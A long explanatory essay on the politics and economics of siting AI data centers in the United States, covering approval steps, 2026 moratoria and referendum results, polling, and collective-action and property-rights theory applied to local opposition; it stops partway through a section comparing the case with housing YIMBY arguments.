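# Where AI Data Centers Should Go: Local Costs, Wider Benefits and the Limits of the NIMBY and YIMBY Framings

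## What an AI data center is and how the siting dispute stands

An AI data center is a building or campus of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need, where companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The people who use those models may live anywhere, but the center's neighbors get the noise, the power lines and the demand on local water, along with whatever jobs and tax revenue it brings. In the United States, where most current evidence comes from, local governments adopted far more restrictions on data centers in 2026 than in all earlier years combined.

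Engineers and utilities describe a data center by the power it can draw. A megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average use of 800 American homes. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, draw from tens of megawatts to several gigawatts. They house thousands of servers and need a steady supply of water to keep cool, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). In New York State, requests to connect large new loads to the grid had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many such requests never lead to construction, because developers often ask for power in several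 places and build in one.

Power reaches the site over high-voltage transmission lines and passes through a substation, a fenced yard of transformers that lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use. A big campus usually needs its own substation, and sometimes a new transmission line across people's land many miles away. Nearly all the electricity the servers consume turns into heat. Some cooling systems remove this heat by evaporating water. Others circulate liquid in a closed loop and release the heat outdoors through fans and chillers, which saves water but generally takes more electricity and can make more noise. The choice of cooling system therefore partly determines what residents complain about.

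Because the servers run day and night, operators keep backup generators on site, typically rows of diesel engines that start when the grid fails. Staff also run them periodically to test them. Gas turbines are a bigger issue because some developers use them to generate their own power on the campus when a utility would need years to deliver enough, which leaves neighbors living near a power plant as well as a data center. In North Dakota, Governor Kelly Armstrong signed a law to streamline the siting of on-site backup generation at data centers and other businesses, according to the governor's office.

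### How a site gets approved

To build a data center, a developer needs agreements from landowners, utilities and several levels of government, since no single permit authorizes the project. The developer may secure some of these agreements before the public hears of the project. The order of the steps varies, and several often happen at the same time.

A developer usually starts by securing land. It or its consultant looks for a large parcel near transmission lines, fiber-optic cable and water, then buys an option from the landowner, which is the right to purchase the land at an agreed price within a set time. Only the landowner has to consent. Because an option costs much less than the land, a company can hold options on several sites or wait out opposition at one. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites Google, which kept its options in Luxembourg while its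 proposed data center there was suspended for years.

Talks with local officials about roads, water and incentives often begin in this period too, under confidentiality agreements. Residents may therefore first learn of a project after their local government has made commitments to it, which weakens any claim that the community consented.

The developer negotiates with the utility for power, and the utility studies what new equipment the load would require. If the utility is investor-owned, a state utility commission approves the rates and terms. A city-owned utility answers to a council or board, and a rural cooperative answers to a board elected by its members. If the project needs a new transmission line or power plant, a state siting board or commission often makes the final decision on where to build it.

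State legislatures write general tax exemptions, such as relief from sales tax on servers, while city councils and county boards grant property-tax abatements and sometimes sell public land. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city promised a developer tax relief and a site for $1 before residents found out. They pressed for a pause on data centers, and the council adopted one, as Miklian recounts. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents voted by roughly two to one to require the city to seek voter approval before granting tax incentives to future data centers, according to Construction Owners' *Wisconsin vote targets data centers* (2026).

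Rezoning is the step most residents see. If current rules reserve the land for farming or houses, the developer asks the local government to change them or grant a special permit. A planning board typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the elected council or county board votes. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, the planning and zoning board and the city council both voted for Applied Digital's $3 billion data center after contentious hearings, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025).

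Some projects don't need that vote. Where the zoning code already allows data centers, a developer can build "by right," which means staff check the plans against the code and no elected body decides whether the project is a good idea. Urbano (2026) reported in *Data Centers* that Prince William County, Virginia, moved in September 2026 to end by-right data center development.

The last step is permitting. State environmental agencies generally issue air permits for generators and turbines, and often permits for large water withdrawals and discharges. Local officials issue building permits. A permit gives the developer rights under the rules in force on the day of issue, so timing matters a great deal. In March 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, approved a 180-day pause on new applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more, but left two projects already in permitting under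 the old rules. A state can also remove or limit a local government's power over these decisions, which is called preemption.

Each body in this chain judges its own part of the project. A utility commission considers rates, an environmental agency considers emissions, and a council considers land use and revenue. In most places, nobody is responsible for adding up the project's total gains and losses, especially those outside the jurisdiction.

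### NIMBYs, YIMBYs and unwanted land uses

AI data centers are an example of what planners call a "locally unwanted land use", or LULU. The American planner Frank Popper coined the term in the early 1980s for facilities that people near the site oppose because of the burdens the facilities put on them. Standard examples are landfills, prisons and airports, which can be well worth building despite local opposition.

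Many of these costs are what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. When a technology company buys land from a farmer and power from a utility, the family next door who will hear the cooling fans is not part of either deal. That family belongs to the host community, which is the people and local government of the place where a facility stands or would stand. The boundaries of a host community are unclear in practice, because the tax payments may go to a whole county while the noise reaches a few streets.

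NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", is a label for people said to want a facility built, but not near them. It is usually an accusation of selfishness. YIMBY, short for "yes in my back yard", is the name a pro-building movement chose for itself in disputes over housing. Its members blame local obstruction for housing shortages and high rents. Both terms are now also used in disputes over data centers.

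The best-known poll shows that the NIMBY framing fits only loosely. In March, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 American adults whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants six times since 2001, and opposition has never exceeded 63%.

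Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes this opposition as a "not in my backyard" attitude. But the question covered only the respondent's own area, so people who want data centers built elsewhere and people who want none built anywhere would give the same answer. There is some sign that people hold the second view. Seventy percent told Gallup that they worry a great deal or a fair amount about the environmental impact of AI data centers in general. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), 71% of Ohio respondents favored a temporary ban on all new data center construction, not just construction near them.

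In April, Gallup ran a follow-up web survey asking people why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five raised local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share raised economic harms such as higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs. Neither survey measured whether people would accept a data center on particular terms. The March question offered no payment and no promises about bills or noise, so the 71% figure measures opposition to a generic data center.

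### The dispute in late 2026

Local governments have acted quickly on that opposition. Miklian counts 603 moratoria (temporary bans on approving new projects) and other restrictions in 445 US counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Of these, 534 date from 2026, 58 from 2025 and 11 from earlier years. More than half of the counties (256) had no recorded data center project when the first restriction passed, so many councils were acting preemptively.

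The 445 are counties in which at least one local government acted, often a city or township whose rules apply only within its own boundary. The count comes from an inventory whose compilers searched systematically only from May to July 2026 and flagged 234 of its 603 records for further checking. A search made in 2026 will also find recent measures more easily than old ones, but that could hardly produce a ninefold jump in a year, and other trackers recorded the same surge. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county moving to pause construction. In one week of September, Urbano recorded eight new moratoria and Kentucky's first permanent ban, in Woodford County. These counts don't show how often such measures stop a project.

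On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states voted on 42 ballot questions specifically about data centers, according to Miklian's count. The restrictive side won every one, with between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. Thirty-two of the questions were binding. Thirteen of the questions proposed permitting or endorsing development, and voters rejected them all, including an advisory question in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% voted no, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). Of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024.

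Two other counts, Trapnell's list of 41 measures in ten states and Fortune's tally of 45, each include only one result that favored the industry. It came from Harwood, the town that had approved the Applied Digital project, where 325 of 430 voters rejected new limits on large industrial developments, according to the Fortune report quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The Harwood measure covered large industry in general, which is probably why it is missing from Miklian's list of questions specific to data centers. A Wisconsin measure is similarly hard to classify because it requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

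"All 42" is accurate for the narrower category, and "all but one" for the broader. These were places where somebody had already made data centers an issue, so the 77% median is not a national figure. Gallup's random sample is a better guide to the country as a whole.

Both support for AI data centers and opposition to them cross party lines. Fortune (2026) reported that President Donald Trump and some union leaders who usually back Democrats favor the projects, citing jobs and competition with China. In the Gallup poll, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed.

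State governments have been slower to act than towns. By July 2026, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine was the first state to come close to a statewide moratorium. Its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April.

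Mills wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states, as quoted in the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. She objected to the bill's effect on one project, at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked for an exemption, and Mills (2026) told legislators she would have signed the bill if it had included one.

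New York then became the first state with a statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses only certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. According to DLA Piper, the order does not affect local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline. It runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

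A broader New York bill passed both houses on June 4, by 44 to 16 and 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. It would impose a one-year moratorium on certain permits and require some large data centers to fund programs for their host communities. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill had still not reached the governor's desk on December 2. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* treats as effectively a moratorium.

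Jay wanted its data center and nearly lost it to a statewide pause. Joliet's voters rejected one that might have benefited people far away. We can't determine whether either place was right by counting votes or moratoria, or by calling people NIMBYs or YIMBYs. We have to ask whether each proposed site is worth its costs and who should bear them.

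## How concentrated costs and diffuse benefits distort siting decisions

A project that would do more good than harm can still fail in every town where a developer proposes it, because the people who would lose have much stronger reasons to fight than the people who would gain. A harmful project can also go ahead if the people who would profit from it are few and well organized. The same argument about how groups behave explains both results, and people on any side of the data center dispute can accept it.

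### Why a small group can beat a large one

The argument comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group whose members share an interest won't necessarily act to advance it, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal.

Groups usually want collective goods from politics, meaning benefits that all members enjoy whether or not they helped to obtain them. If a regulator lowers electricity rates, customers who never lobbied for the change pay the lower rate too. Each customer does best by leaving the lobbying to others, and if they all reason this way, nobody lobbies.

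Olson expressed this as a formula in which V is the value of the good to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value that one member receives, and C is the cost of obtaining the good. A member would gain from paying the whole cost alone if F × V is greater than C. Somebody in a group of five may well be in that position, but almost certainly nobody in a group of five million is, and one person's contribution to a group that large is too small to affect the outcome anyway. Olson concluded that large groups stay inactive unless somebody coerces the members or rewards them separately for taking part. Groups whose members have unequal stakes do better, because one member may have enough at stake to act alone while the others benefit without contributing.

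In *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977), the policy scholar Michael O'Hare applied this reasoning to unwanted facilities. He argued that neighbors who are not compensated for their losses will block or stall a beneficial project at each possible site, so it never gets built. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (1983), roughly estimated the most that each beneficiary would do to support such a project. Someone who would save $10 a year from a new power plant, discounting future savings at 10% a year, gains about $100 in total. That person would spend at most $100 worth of time or money supporting the plant, while the family next door may be worried about the value of its house.

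### A worked example

Suppose a facility would be worth $2 to each of 50 million people, or $100 million in all. It would cost each of 3,000 nearby households $10,000 in noise, spoiled views and lower house prices, or $30 million in all. Its net benefit would be $70 million.

Now suppose that one more speaker at a public hearing would change the chance of approval by one percentage point, which is a generous assumption. Speaking is then worth $100 to a neighbor, and many neighbors will give up an evening for that. It is worth only two cents to a beneficiary, so no beneficiaries will come. The council therefore hears from the developer and a room full of angry residents, and members who want to be reelected have good reason to vote no.

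Three thousand households are not a small group by Olson's standard, and each would still prefer to leave the work to the others. But O'Hare and colleagues list several reasons why neighbors organize more easily than their numbers suggest. An organizer knows where to find them. They often know each other, so a household that does nothing may feel pressure to help. They also face a loss, which people generally feel more keenly than the missed gain that the beneficiaries risk. Actual losses are also uneven, so a family beside the substation might lose $60,000 and hire a lawyer without help from the rest.

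Next, raise the loss to $40,000 per household and leave everything else alone.

| | Loss of $10,000 per household | Loss of $40,000 per household |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit (50 million people at $2 each) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total local cost (3,000 households) | $30 million | $120 million |
| Net benefit | $70 million | −$20 million |
| One household's stake compared with one beneficiary's | 5,000 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |

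The project now does net harm, but the fight looks much the same. The beneficiaries are as silent as before. The neighbors have the same hearings, lawsuits and elections available, and they already had reason to use all of them when the loss was $10,000. They also have little reason to compromise in either case. O'Hare and colleagues point out that when no compensation is possible, the facility either goes ahead or doesn't, and a neighbor who is willing to talk may only look weak and make construction more likely.

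The project stops being worthwhile when the loss passes about $33,300 per household. Nobody watching the hearing could tell whether the town's loss was above or below that amount, so the intensity of opposition does not show whether a project is worth building.

Opposition can be some evidence of local harm, because people who stand to lose more will usually fight harder. If a company proposed identical facilities in two similar towns, fiercer opposition in one would be some evidence of greater damage there, although the residents might just have more money, more free time or a better organizer. But net benefit also depends on the gains, and the neighbors' behavior is almost no guide to those. In the earlier example with the $10,000 loss, cutting the gain from $2 to 50 cents per person would reduce the total benefit to $25 million, which is $5 million less than the local cost, yet the neighbors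 would have no reason to do anything differently.

Officials who understand this will start to discount opposition. O'Hare and colleagues think officials are right to do so if residents attack good projects as vigorously as bad ones. But officials then respond only to groups powerful enough to force them, so facilities end up where the neighbors are weakest, which may not be where the facilities do the least damage.

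Calling the 3,000 households in the example NIMBYs doesn't help decide whether to build, because they would behave the same way if the project were a $20 million mistake for the country. The existence of a noisy minority doesn't justify the YIMBY presumption in favor of approval either. O'Hare and colleagues found that opponents were usually as sincere and public-spirited as supporters, and that people on both sides generally acted rationally on what they knew.

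Ballot questions, such as those of November 2026, measure what residents want better than turnout at a hearing does, because voting takes little effort and free riding matters less. But only residents of the jurisdiction can vote, and most of the people who would gain from a data center live elsewhere. So although a large majority for restrictions is good evidence of what those voters expected for themselves and their town, it is a poor measure of the net effect on everyone.

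### When the concentrated interest wants to build

So far the developer has had no stake in the example. Suppose instead that it keeps $40 million of the $100 million as profit and the other $60 million goes to the 50 million users, at $1.20 each. The developer's F, in Olson's terms, is then 0.4, and it doesn't need to recruit volunteers. Even in the harmful version of the project, where neighbors lose $120 million, the developer would gain from spending any amount under $40 million to win approval.

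Olson wrote that a small industry seeking a tariff or a tax loophole will sometimes succeed even if most of the population loses as a result. The same reasoning explains how a company can push through a bad power plant, as well as how neighbors can defeat a good one.

The sociologist Harvey Molotch argued in *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976) that the people most active in local politics are those with the most to gain from more intensive use of land, such as property owners, developers, bankers, real estate agents and the lawyers who work for them. The local newspaper belongs to this coalition because population growth increases its sales of papers and advertising. Officials also join and promote the area to industry. The public usually pays the extra cost of roads and utilities. Molotch concluded that in many circumstances local growth transfers wealth and quality of life from ordinary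 residents to part of the local elite.

Supporters of a project typically answer that growth brings jobs. Molotch replied that attracting an employer only changes where the jobs go, since the employer would have built somewhere anyway, and that workers from other places move in to take many of them. He found that in both the 1950s and the 1960s, about half of the 25 fastest-growing American metropolitan areas had unemployment above the average for all metropolitan areas. He also found no significant relationship across California's metropolitan areas between growth from 1960 to 1966 and unemployment in 1966.

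These figures are weak evidence about any one facility because they concern population growth across whole metropolitan areas. They also don't cover wages or tax revenue, and tax revenue is often what a small town wants most from a data center. A town with few employers may also care a great deal about where the jobs go, even if the national total stays the same. Molotch's argument is more useful as a warning that the people who speak for a town may not stand to gain or lose what most residents do. *The Urban Growth Machine*, a collection of essays published two decades later, notes that attempts to apply his theory outside the United States ran into conceptual and empirical problems.

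Data centers fit parts of Molotch's account well. A technology company based elsewhere has no special interest in a particular county's growth, and Molotch expected executives of such companies to play a smaller part in local politics than home-grown business owners. But a farmer with 500 acres to sell has a large stake in approval, as does a county treasurer with a budget gap, and confidentiality agreements mean they tend to know about the project before other residents do. Builders therefore have their greatest advantage before residents hear of the project. Once there is a public hearing to attend, opponents are in their strongest position.

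A majority vote can also approve a project that does more harm than good. Imagine a county of 20,000 households in which a project would cut taxes by $1,000 for each of 17,000 households and cost each of the other 3,000 a net $10,000. The project would easily win a referendum, even though its losses would total $30 million and its gains only $17 million. Hamilton and Eynan (2022) built a general model of this problem for noxious facilities such as landfills, and found that majority rule leads localities to decisions whose total costs exceed their total benefits. The size of the problem depends on how severe the harm is and where people live relative to the site.

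### Two meanings of "worth building"

The worked example treated a project as worth building if its total gains exceed its total losses. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A project passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay compensation.

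A stricter test is whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The facility with a net benefit of $70 million passes the Kaldor-Hicks test but is not a Pareto improvement, because 3,000 households each lose $10,000. If the beneficiaries covered those losses in full, it would pass both tests. *Compensating the Losers*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, points out that comparing benefits and costs identifies the projects where full compensation is possible but does not determine whether anyone ought to pay it.

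The Pareto test is too strict to use on its own. Almost every large project makes somebody worse off, and finding and compensating everyone harmed is practically impossible, so a government that applied the test literally would build almost nothing.

The Kaldor-Hicks test has the opposite weakness, since a project can pass it while ruining a few people. Its defenders reply that gains and losses even out over many projects, so a person who loses from one power line benefits from ten others. That is plausible for small losses that fall at random, but much less so if developers keep choosing the same places because the land is cheap and the transmission lines are already there. Even if losses did even out eventually, neighbors would still have good reason to fight the project proposed near them.

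Leaving losers uncompensated also does a less obvious kind of harm. O'Hare and colleagues give the example of 100 families choosing between houses in two cities. A house in the first city is worth 1 unit to each family, and a house in the second is worth 0.8. Then a facility is proposed in the first city, with a 1% chance of ruining any given house and turning the gain of 1 into a loss of 10. On average the first city is still the better choice, at 0.89. But people dislike large risks, and if a family dreads the loss of 10 as though it were 20, the first city feels worth only 0.79. All 100 families choose the second city and together give up 9 units of value. If they could count on compensation, they would choose the first. O'Hare and colleagues call such losses "demoralization costs". The idea applies to anyone who now hesitates to buy a house beside open farmland in case it becomes a data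 center campus, although the size of this effect would have to be measured.

### Why the two sides don't simply make a deal

If a project is worth $70 million more than it costs, there should be a bargain that suits everybody. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase worked out when people would reach it. He began by arguing that harm such as a data center's noise is reciprocal. The noise harms the neighbors, but stopping it harms the developer and its customers, so Coase asked which harm was more serious.

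Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighboring farm. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. In both cases he will keep the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

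Medema (2020), a historian of economics, states the theorem that others drew from this paper: if people are rational and making deals costs nothing, resources go to efficient uses regardless of who initially holds the legal rights.

To apply this to the facility, suppose the developer could collect the whole $100 million from its customers through prices. If each household would lose $10,000, neighbors with a right to block the project would accept $30 million or a little more, which the developer could afford. If the developer had the right to build, the neighbors would offer at most $30 million to stop it, and the developer would refuse. The facility is therefore built whoever holds the right. If each household would lose $40,000, the facility isn't built in either case, because the developer couldn't afford the $120 million needed to compensate the neighbors, and if it had the right to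 build, they could pay it something over $100 million not to.

Coase recognized that bargaining has costs in practice. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He gave smoke that affects a vast number of people as a case where these costs might be too high. With 3,000 households, two problems stand out.

One problem is holdouts. Suppose all 3,000 households have to agree, the developer can pay them at most $100 million in total, and it has promised $10,000 to each of the first 2,999. The project is worth nothing without the last signature, so the last household can demand about $70 million, and every household would like to be last. Less extreme demands can also wreck the deal. The total passes $100 million if households ask for more than about $33,300 on average, and the developer has no way of knowing that their true loss is only $10,000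 each.

The other is free riding, which matters most when the developer has the right to build. In the harmful version of the project, the neighbors would need to raise more than $100 million to stop it. Each household would benefit from stopping it whether or not it contributed, so the neighbors would almost certainly raise too little and the project would go ahead.

The size of the local cost can also depend on who holds the right to decide whether the area stays quiet. Suppose each household would accept no less than $40,000 to put up with the facility but could raise only $15,000 to keep it away. The first figure is the household's willingness to accept. If an economist uses it, the total local cost is $120 million and the project fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the economist uses what households could pay, the cost is $45 million and the project passes. The economist has to choose a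 measure before starting the calculation, and that choice amounts to an assumption about whether the neighbors were entitled to the quiet they had.

### A veto, damages or nothing

Bargaining is costly, so it matters a great deal who holds the rights at the start. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that lawmakers must first decide who holds a right, or "entitlement", and then how to protect it.

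Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying the holder damages that a court or agency sets, and the holder can't refuse. If a right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it.

The table applies this to the worked example. It assumes that the developer can collect the full $100 million and that courts measure losses correctly.

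| What the neighbors hold | Loss of $10,000 per household | Loss of $40,000 per household |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for each household | Goes ahead only if the developer can get past the holdouts | Does not go ahead |
| A right to damages | Goes ahead, and neighbors receive $30 million | Does not go ahead, because damages would be $120 million |
| Nothing | Goes ahead, and neighbors bear the $30 million loss | Goes ahead unless neighbors can raise over $100 million to stop it |

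Damages look like the best rule here because they lead to the right decision in both columns and fully compensate the neighbors. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains more generally that damages let a party that values the right more take it and pay without negotiating first, so high bargaining costs no longer prevent the transfer.

But the result depends heavily on courts getting the figure right. Suppose each household's true loss is $40,000, but a court counts only the $25,000 fall in the price of its house and leaves out the years of bad sleep. The developer pays $75 million, keeps $25 million, and builds a project that does $20 million of net harm. A household that would never have accepted $25,000 has no remedy. A veto protects people from that mistake, but it also lets holdouts block some good projects.

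When nobody knows whether a project is worth its costs, Calabresi and Melamed would put the costs on the party best placed to weigh them against the benefits. If it is unclear who that is, they would put the costs on the party that can correct a mistake through bargaining at the lowest cost. A data center developer is a single company that knows its own plans and profits, while its neighbors are numerous and poorly informed. That favors giving the neighbors some kind of right, though not a separate veto for every household.

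American practice mixes all of these rules. Where a data center needs rezoning, the council holds a veto on behalf of everyone in its area. The developer can then negotiate with one body, which largely removes the holdout problem but creates the risk that the council will accept a payment that is good for the county as a whole and leaves the nearest streets worse off. Where developers can build by right, the neighbors have almost no protection beyond environmental permits and the possibility of a nuisance suit. Maine's vetoed moratorium would have worked like an inalienable right while it lasted, because even a willing town such as Jay could not have accepted a data center.

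These rights can change hands. According to Resources' *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste*, the right to handle waste in an American industrial area once belonged firmly to the developer, and people treated hazardous waste dumps as little more than ordinary garbage dumps. Federal legislation in 1976 recognized hazardous waste as a serious threat to health, and contamination at Love Canal, New York, made it national news soon afterwards. In 1986 Robert Cameron Mitchell and Richard Carson proposed giving communities an explicit right to refuse hazardous waste facilities. Prince William County's move to end by-right development of data centers shifts rights in the same direction.

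### When every town refuses

Giving each town a veto solves one problem but may create another. Suppose developers propose ten facilities, one in each of ten towns. Each facility costs its host town $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of the ten towns, including the host.

A town that refuses avoids $30 million in costs and gives up $10 million in benefits. It is $20 million better off whatever the other nine do, so a council that looks after its own residents will refuse. If all ten refuse, each town gets nothing, whereas if all ten accept, each bears $30 million in costs and receives $100 million in benefits, for a net gain of $70 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes its own best choice and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

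If the local cost is instead $120 million per facility, refusing is still the best choice for each town, but it is now also best for the group, since ten acceptances would leave every town $20 million worse off. Refusals across hundreds of counties could therefore be either a collective failure or a correct collective judgment.

O'Hare and colleagues describe some cases that look like this failure. Developers tried and failed thirteen times in about ten years to build an oil refinery in New England. In Massachusetts, three communities obtained laws in 1979 to keep out hazardous waste plants, although only a tiny minority of their residents opposed safe processing of such waste regardless of location. When a state report identified three suitable disposal sites, the legislature immediately banned the use of all three. By 1983 the state had almost no such facilities.

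The Massachusetts case fits the dilemma better than the refineries do, because most residents apparently wanted the waste plants that their combined refusals prevented. Thirteen failed attempts to build a refinery in New England don't show that the region needed one. O'Hare and colleagues acknowledge that opponents of nuclear power were often happy when local refusals added up to no plants, because they wanted none anywhere. Data centers may be closer to the nuclear case. Most people in the Ohio poll wanted a pause everywhere, so a temporary halt everywhere would not have gone against their wishes. It could still be a mistake if the benefits to everyone are larger than they think.

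A prisoner's dilemma can also arise among towns that want the same facility. Molotch stressed that localities compete for a limited amount of investment. Suppose a data center would bring $20 million in tax revenue, after local costs, to whichever of ten towns gets it. Each town can improve its chances by offering a tax break, and a town that wins with a $19 million break still comes out $1 million ahead. Bidding can therefore transfer most of the $20 million to the developer. If the developer would have built in one of the ten towns anyway, the towns as a group would have done better if none had bid.

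## The case for building and for limiting local vetoes

When each town refuses a project that would leave the country better off overall, one remedy is for a state or the federal government to make the decision instead, as some supporters of data centers want. But supporters want data centers built for different reasons, and several of those reasons do little to justify overriding a town.

### Computing as national infrastructure

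Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), he compares data centers to highways, without which cars would have been far less useful. He argues that a country can't lead the world in AI while opposing the infrastructure AI runs on, and that blocking data centers saves some land now but sacrifices investment and national security later.

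In *Powering Innovation*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, Sujai Shivakumar and Shruti Sharma make a fuller version of the argument. They describe computing as a general input to the economy, as electricity was in the twentieth century. They want it located in the United States so that sensitive data and important AI systems stay under American jurisdiction. They also argue that developers don't capture all the benefits of what they build, which gives governments a reason to step in. CSIS paid for the report from its general funds, with no direct sponsor.

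Politicians usually argue for building data centers by pointing to competition with China. Opposing a moratorium, Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." The Washington Examiner column that quotes him puts the American share of the world's hyperscale data centers at 54% and warns that delay will push investment abroad. President Trump has mostly appealed to communities' self-interest. *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026) reports that he has urged them to accept data centers for the jobs and tax revenue. In August he wrote that places that refuse will "end up being backwards and poor."

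The national argument is about how much computing the United States should have, and much less about where in the country to put it. A server in Wyoming is under American jurisdiction just as much as one in Illinois. Miklian lists restrictions in only about one in seven US counties. A supporter who argues that a particular town must accept a data center because the country needs it has to show that other places won't do.

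The argument is also stronger for some data centers than for others. A campus that serves the military has a better claim to national importance than one that stores personal videos. But the public is more supportive of everyday uses. In an August 2026 online poll of 2,007 adults that ITIF released with the research firm Public First, 42% supported building more data centers in America for banking, streaming and photo storage, and 24% were opposed. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% were opposed.

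Shivakumar and Sharma recommend old industrial sites and federal property, and would tie tax incentives to community benefits agreements, which are contracts that promise a host specified payments or protections. They don't ask the government to override local vetoes. This fits their reasoning, because if a data center produces benefits that its owner can't charge for, the government can subsidize it or help pay its neighbors without taking away a town's vote.

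### A quiet neighbor that pays taxes

Another group of supporters thinks the costs to neighbors are small. Christian Britschgi, who covers land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, made this case at length in *The Joys of Data Centers* (2026). In Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse*, he describes data centers as about as low-impact as a land use can be. They have small staffs, so they add little traffic and need few public services. He also says they produce little noise or pollution and use about as much water as an office building.

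Britschgi's main example is Project Stratos, a 40,000-acre development in Box Elder County, Utah, that would provide data services to the military. The county commission approved it in May 2026 over the objections of hundreds of residents. One commissioner, Tyler Vincent, said that people have property rights and can do what they like with their land. But the extent of landowners' rights is in dispute here, because the neighbors may have a right to quiet.

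Stratos is an odd example of a low-emission facility, because its sponsors plan to build a natural gas plant on the site. Britschgi's description fits a medium-sized building on grid power much better than a campus with its own power station. His reply on water is stronger, because the developers are buying existing rights from private owners and so would not add to total consumption.

The journalist Eric Levitz concedes more in Vox's *Data centers could actually be good for your hometown* (2026). He accepts that data centers can add to local air pollution and often raise electricity bills, although he thinks critics have greatly exaggerated their effect on water. He weighs these harms against higher wages and lower property taxes. He expects both residents and companies to gain in places with sound environmental rules, a fairly clean and robust grid, and a progressive tax code. This gives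 some towns a good reason to accept a data center, but it also supports letting towns refuse, because a town with a weak grid might be worse off with the same building.

### Does the YIMBY argument carry over from housing?

YIMBYs developed their argument for cities where housing is scarce. Existing homeowners bear the construction noise and extra traffic from a new apartment building and may prefer that house prices stay high. The people who would live in the building often can't vote in that town yet. Each suburb therefore has reason to refuse, and rents rise across the region. YIMBYs want state legislatures to limit what towns can refuse, because legislatures also represent renters and employers from the rest of the region. They also favor by-right approval for new housing.

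State lawmakers have adopted much of this program. The American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* describes a wide range of recent laws on residential zoning, some of which directly limit a town's power to exclude certain kinds of housing. Britschgi thinks the strategy has been relatively successful so far, with new backyard units and apartments going up in some of the places most hostile to them.

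The argument depends on two features of housing that data centers lack. First, housing benefits the people who live near it. More homes in a region tend to hold down rents there, so nearby renters gain something even if the project annoys them. AI services cost the same whether or not a town hosts the servers. In the earlier example, the facility is worth $2 to each person. If 9,000 people live in the 3,000 nearby households, their share of the benefit is $18,000, against local costs of $30 million, and they would receive the same $18,000 if the facility went to another state.

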